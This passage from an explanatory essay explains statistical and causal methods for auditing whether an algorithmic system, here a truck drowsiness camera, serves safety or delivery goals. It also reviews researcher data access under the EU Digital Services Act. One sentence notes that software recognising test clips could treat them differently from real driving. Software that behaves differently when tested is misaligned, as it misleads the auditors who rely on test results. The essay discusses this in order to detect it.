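The breaks favour delivery over liability, which predicted 50%, by only 1.7 to 1. Written instructions should distinguish the two better. Suppose the delivery objective predicts a written instruction after 30% of alerts, the liability objective predicts one after 90%, and the auditor finds that nine of the ten drivers got one. If the ten cases are independent, that favours liability by about 2,800 to 1. But if the software sends the instruction automatically, somebody made one decision to turn the feature on, so the auditor has one observation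 instead of ten, and it favours liability by only 3 to 1.

### What if the predictions are wrong?

The figure of 256 depends heavily on the two percentages. If a safety-minded company would order breaks after 60% of alerts and a delivery-minded one after 40%, three breaks in ten alerts favour the delivery objective by only 5 to 1.

The ratio can also fail to show that both predictions are wrong. Five breaks in ten would favour neither objective, but that result would be about nine times as likely if the true break rate were 50% as it would be at either 80% or 20%. The calculation compares only the objectives on the auditor's list, so the auditor should also check whether the best of them fits the results well.

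The company might reply that its supervisors can take a tired driver off the road only when they have a spare driver, which is about half the time. That halves both predictions, to 40% and 10%. The same three breaks in ten now favour the safety objective by nearly 4 to 1.

The company's excuse reverses the result, so the auditor should check it against the depot's rosters, which will show which alerts came when a spare driver was available. The auditor can exclude the other alerts because, on the company's account, they wouldn't have led to a break under any objective.

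| Alerts with a spare driver available | Breaks | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 256 to 1 for delivery |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 to 1 for delivery |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Even |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 to 1 for safety |

Even a real shortage is only a partial defence, because a supervisor without a spare driver can still tell the tired one to pull over and deliver late. The company also decides how many relief drivers to employ. The shortage is itself evidence for the delivery objective if the safety manager asked for six and the finance department approved one, but not if the company advertised six well-paid posts and filled only one.

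### Fixing the predictions in advance

An auditor who has already seen three breaks in ten could decide that the safety objective had predicted 35% all along. To prevent this, auditors can preregister the test, as researchers did when they audited Twitter's feed. Here, they would give a third party the table, the percentages, the rules for excluding alerts and the planned calculation before opening the main records. They should then leave the ten pilot alerts out of the final count, because those alerts may have influenced the predictions.

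The closer the two predictions are, the more alerts the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor chooses safety as the objective if most alerts led to breaks, and delivery otherwise. If safety predicts breaks after 80% of alerts and delivery predicts 20%, seven alerts keep the risk of a wrong answer to about 3%. If the predictions are 60% and 40%, the auditor needs about 65 alerts to keep the risk to 5%.

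Those numbers hold only if every alert is a separate piece of evidence, but one supervisor's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each supervisor handled 20 alerts and the correlation between the same supervisor's decisions were 0.1, the standard correction would multiply the required sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The auditor would then need about 190 alerts instead of 65.

Severe alerts arrive unpredictably, so the auditor may not know how many there will be. The auditor can still use the likelihood ratio. If the safety prediction is right and the alerts are independent, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 256 to 1 in favor of delivery is at most 1 in 256, even if the auditor keeps adding alerts and stops when the ratio most favors delivery.

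### Queries only

An auditor with the least access can only feed inputs to the software and see what comes out. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for this situation that tests rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly on inputs x and x′". For example, two users who differ only in sexual orientation should see similar advertisements. The auditor runs both inputs, estimates the process that produced each set of results, and checks whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

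An auditor could adapt this to the camera if the software receives data about each truck's load. The auditor takes 400 clips of drowsy drivers, labels a random half "urgent load" and the rest "routine", and counts the alerts. When the result is a simple yes or no, the test finds a difference if

(θ − θ′)² / (θ(1 − θ)) ≥ (2/m) × χ²,

where θ and θ′ are the two alert rates, m is the number of clips in each group, and χ² is a figure from a standard statistical table, 3.84 for a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose the camera sends alerts for 60% of the routine clips and 48% of the urgent ones. The left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.038, so the auditor concludes that the software treats urgent loads differently. With 100 clips in each group, the right side would be 0.077 and the same gap would prove nothing.

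The cap on false positives applies to each pair of inputs. An auditor who tested 20 unrelated labels at 5% each would have a 64% chance of flagging an innocent company at least once. Cen and Shah suggest that the auditor can instead allow a set share of pairs to fail.

Some tests need a reference point more than a matched pair. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose a baseline feed, such as the chronological feed in the Twitter audit. For the camera, the baseline might be the supplier's factory settings. However, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, the baseline feed will contain them too. Similarly, factory settings may suit the supplier better than the driver.

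Queries can reveal a biased camera. They can't reveal what supervisors do with an accurate one.

### Decision records

Records of alerts, breaks, rosters and deliveries cover the supervisors as well, but auditors can easily mistake a correlation in them for a cause. For example, breaks may become rarer in December because managers care more about deliveries then, or because half the relief drivers are on holiday.

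*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of measurement. An associational measurement describes what happened, such as drivers' break rate in December. An interventional one describes what would happen if somebody changed something, such as the break rate if the company stopped penalising late deliveries. A counterfactual one describes what would have happened in a past case under different conditions, such as whether the driver who crashed on Tuesday would have rested if there had been no penalty. Sharma and colleagues warn that counterfactual measurements are hard, and sometimes impossible, to obtain.

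For either causal kind, the auditor has to name the change, the outcome and the number used to summarise that outcome. Here these could be removing lateness penalties, a rest break within 30 minutes, and the difference in break rates. Sharma and colleagues also criticise existing measures for looking only one step ahead. For example, if supervisors punish drivers for alerts this month, drivers may cover their cameras next month. The auditor would then see fewer alerts and perhaps a better break rate.

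### Experiments on the live system

An experiment can measure the effect of penalties. Each week for three months, head office picks half the depots at random and pays their lateness penalties from a central budget. If the break rate is 55% when head office pays and 30% when it doesn't, the penalties were preventing many breaks. The auditor shouldn't randomly switch off alarms, because that could kill someone.

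Changing one thing at a time can still miss the cause. Suppose the dispatch software mutes alerts from trucks within an hour of the depot, and supervisors lose a bonus when loads arrive late. If the auditor turns off only the mute, supervisors ignore the alerts to protect their bonuses. If the auditor removes only the bonus, supervisors never see the alerts. Neither change alone leads to more breaks near the depot, so an auditor who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither the mute nor the bonus prevents breaks.

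*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this problem can be in recommender systems. In its main example, nine routes each propose films for a user, a second step merges the proposals into 200 candidates, and a ranking model displays ten. *Mary Poppins* came 15th, so the user didn't see it. One of the routes had never proposed the film, and switching that route off made no difference. Switching off three other routes also left the film out of the top ten. But when the researchers switched off all four, the film rose to sixth place, because the first route had been supporting rival films that took up the space.

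Li and colleagues examined 258,809 cases in three datasets. When they switched off one control at a time, they found at most 7.45% of the instances in which a control was responsible, and only 0.36% in one setting. Two systems can also behave almost identically for different reasons. When the researchers compared versions of the system whose results differed in fewer than 3% of cases, the sets of responsible routes differed by 21% to 54%.

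To avoid these mistakes, the auditor specifies the disputed event, the controls in question, who owns each one and what changes are allowed, then tries every combination of settings, rerunning all the later steps each time. Nine on-off controls give 512 combinations. Software can run that many, but a supervisor can't repeat the same night 512 times, so the haulage auditor would have to pick a few combinations and try them at different depots. The method also doesn't establish intent or legal liability. It could show that the mute and the bonus together prevented a break, but the auditor would still need to find out why the company had introduced them.

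### Documents and budgets

The reasons are most likely to be in internal documents. The request for the mute might give late loads as the reason, or false alarms near depots, where drivers squint at floodlights. An email from the company's lawyers might explain why the office receives fewer alerts than the cab. Budgets are useful because they record how the company chose between objectives that both cost money, for example by funding relief drivers or faster loading equipment.

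Documents can mislead too. A manager who wants money for a safety project may promise the finance department that it will speed up deliveries, and an auditor who read only that proposal would wrongly conclude that the company put deliveries ahead of safety. The auditor should therefore register predictions about documents. If the objective is safety, for example, the auditor would expect to find some record of managers accepting fewer deliveries to reduce fatigue.

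### People who use their judgement, and people who know they are being watched

Suppose twelve supervisors handle equally many alerts and their overall break rate is 30%. Each might order breaks 30% of the time, or two might order them 80% of the time and the other ten 20% of the time, in which case no supervisor matches the average. The auditor can learn more from how managers treat the two unusual supervisors. If the two lose their bonuses over late loads, that is evidence that the system serves delivery, whereas if managers ask them to train the other ten, that is evidence that it serves safety.

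Some refusals will be good decisions, such as when a supervisor phones the driver and learns that he had only sneezed. The auditor could ask independent reviewers to judge each clip without telling them what the supervisor did, and then count only the alerts the reviewers consider genuine.

An audit can also change what it measures. Supervisors who know about it may order more breaks, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Software that recognises test clips could treat them differently from real driving. The auditor can compare the weeks before and after the company announced the audit, and check the reported breaks against records kept for other reasons, such as fuel receipts and parking tickets.

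If breaks rose from 30% to 70% in the week of the announcement, with the same rosters and number of relief drivers, the company could have ordered those breaks all along. Its claim that it lacked spare drivers would look weak.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The haulage company gave the auditor access. If an owner refuses, an outsider needs a legal right to the data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers that right for some systems, but not for a fleet camera. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that the right applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

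How much outsiders can see of a platform depends on who they are. Regulators can demand data and require a platform to explain its algorithms. Platforms must also undergo independent audits and publish the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes this year's risk assessments and audits as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir have helped to build a searchable library of them.

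Researchers can ask a platform for data already public on its site. For anything else, they must become "vetted researchers" under the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The national regulator where the platform is based, usually Ireland's, should normally decide within 80 working days whether to request the data for them. A platform can't refuse just because the data are commercially sensitive, but the regulator may make researchers analyse them in a secure environment without taking a copy.

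The research also has to concern a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content, or a platform's measures against one. A proposal to test whether a platform removes illegal posts less often when it expects them to be popular would probably qualify. It would need much the same data as a proposal to find out whether moderation really serves engagement, which might not qualify.

This route has been open since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also described platforms' catalogues of available data as underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers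 had asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different users. These results would be especially useful for an audit of objectives because they would reveal which version a company kept when one was better for users and the other for engagement.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an early rejection of a data request. Their team wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for user reports and internal moderation guidelines, among other things. They applied on the day the portal opened and heard in February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise applicants to treat the request as a legal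 procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more firmly, fining X €120 million under the DSA. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes the decision as limiting how platforms can restrict researchers' access. Weller recommended combining DSA requests with other methods, including scraping and user-donated data. The researchers audited Twitter's feed in roughly this way.
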